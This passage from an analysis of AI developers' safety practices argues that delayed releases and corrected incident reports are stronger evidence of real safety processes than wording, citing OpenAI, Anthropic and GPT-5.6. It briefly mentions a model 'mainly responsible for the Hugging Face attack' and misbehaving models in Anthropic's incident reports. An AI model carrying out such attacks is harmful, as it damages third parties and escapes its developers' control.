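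A delayed release is more direct evidence than wording that a safety process isn't hollow, since a hollow process by definition doesn't change what the company releases. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra and some of its training runs, and locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to cybersecurity firms so that they could fix flaws first. Unlike adding a number to a card, these decisions lost the companies revenue or time.

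The reason for a delay still matters. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it wrote in the card that it had done so at the US government's request. Without that explanation, the limited release might have looked like caution prompted by OpenAI's own tests.

Corrections of earlier claims are also hard to fake, because the developer has to admit that it was wrong. Anthropic's September report made the company look worse than its July account had, both in the number of incidents and in the behaviour of its models. However, Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, so the discovery was not entirely its own initiative.
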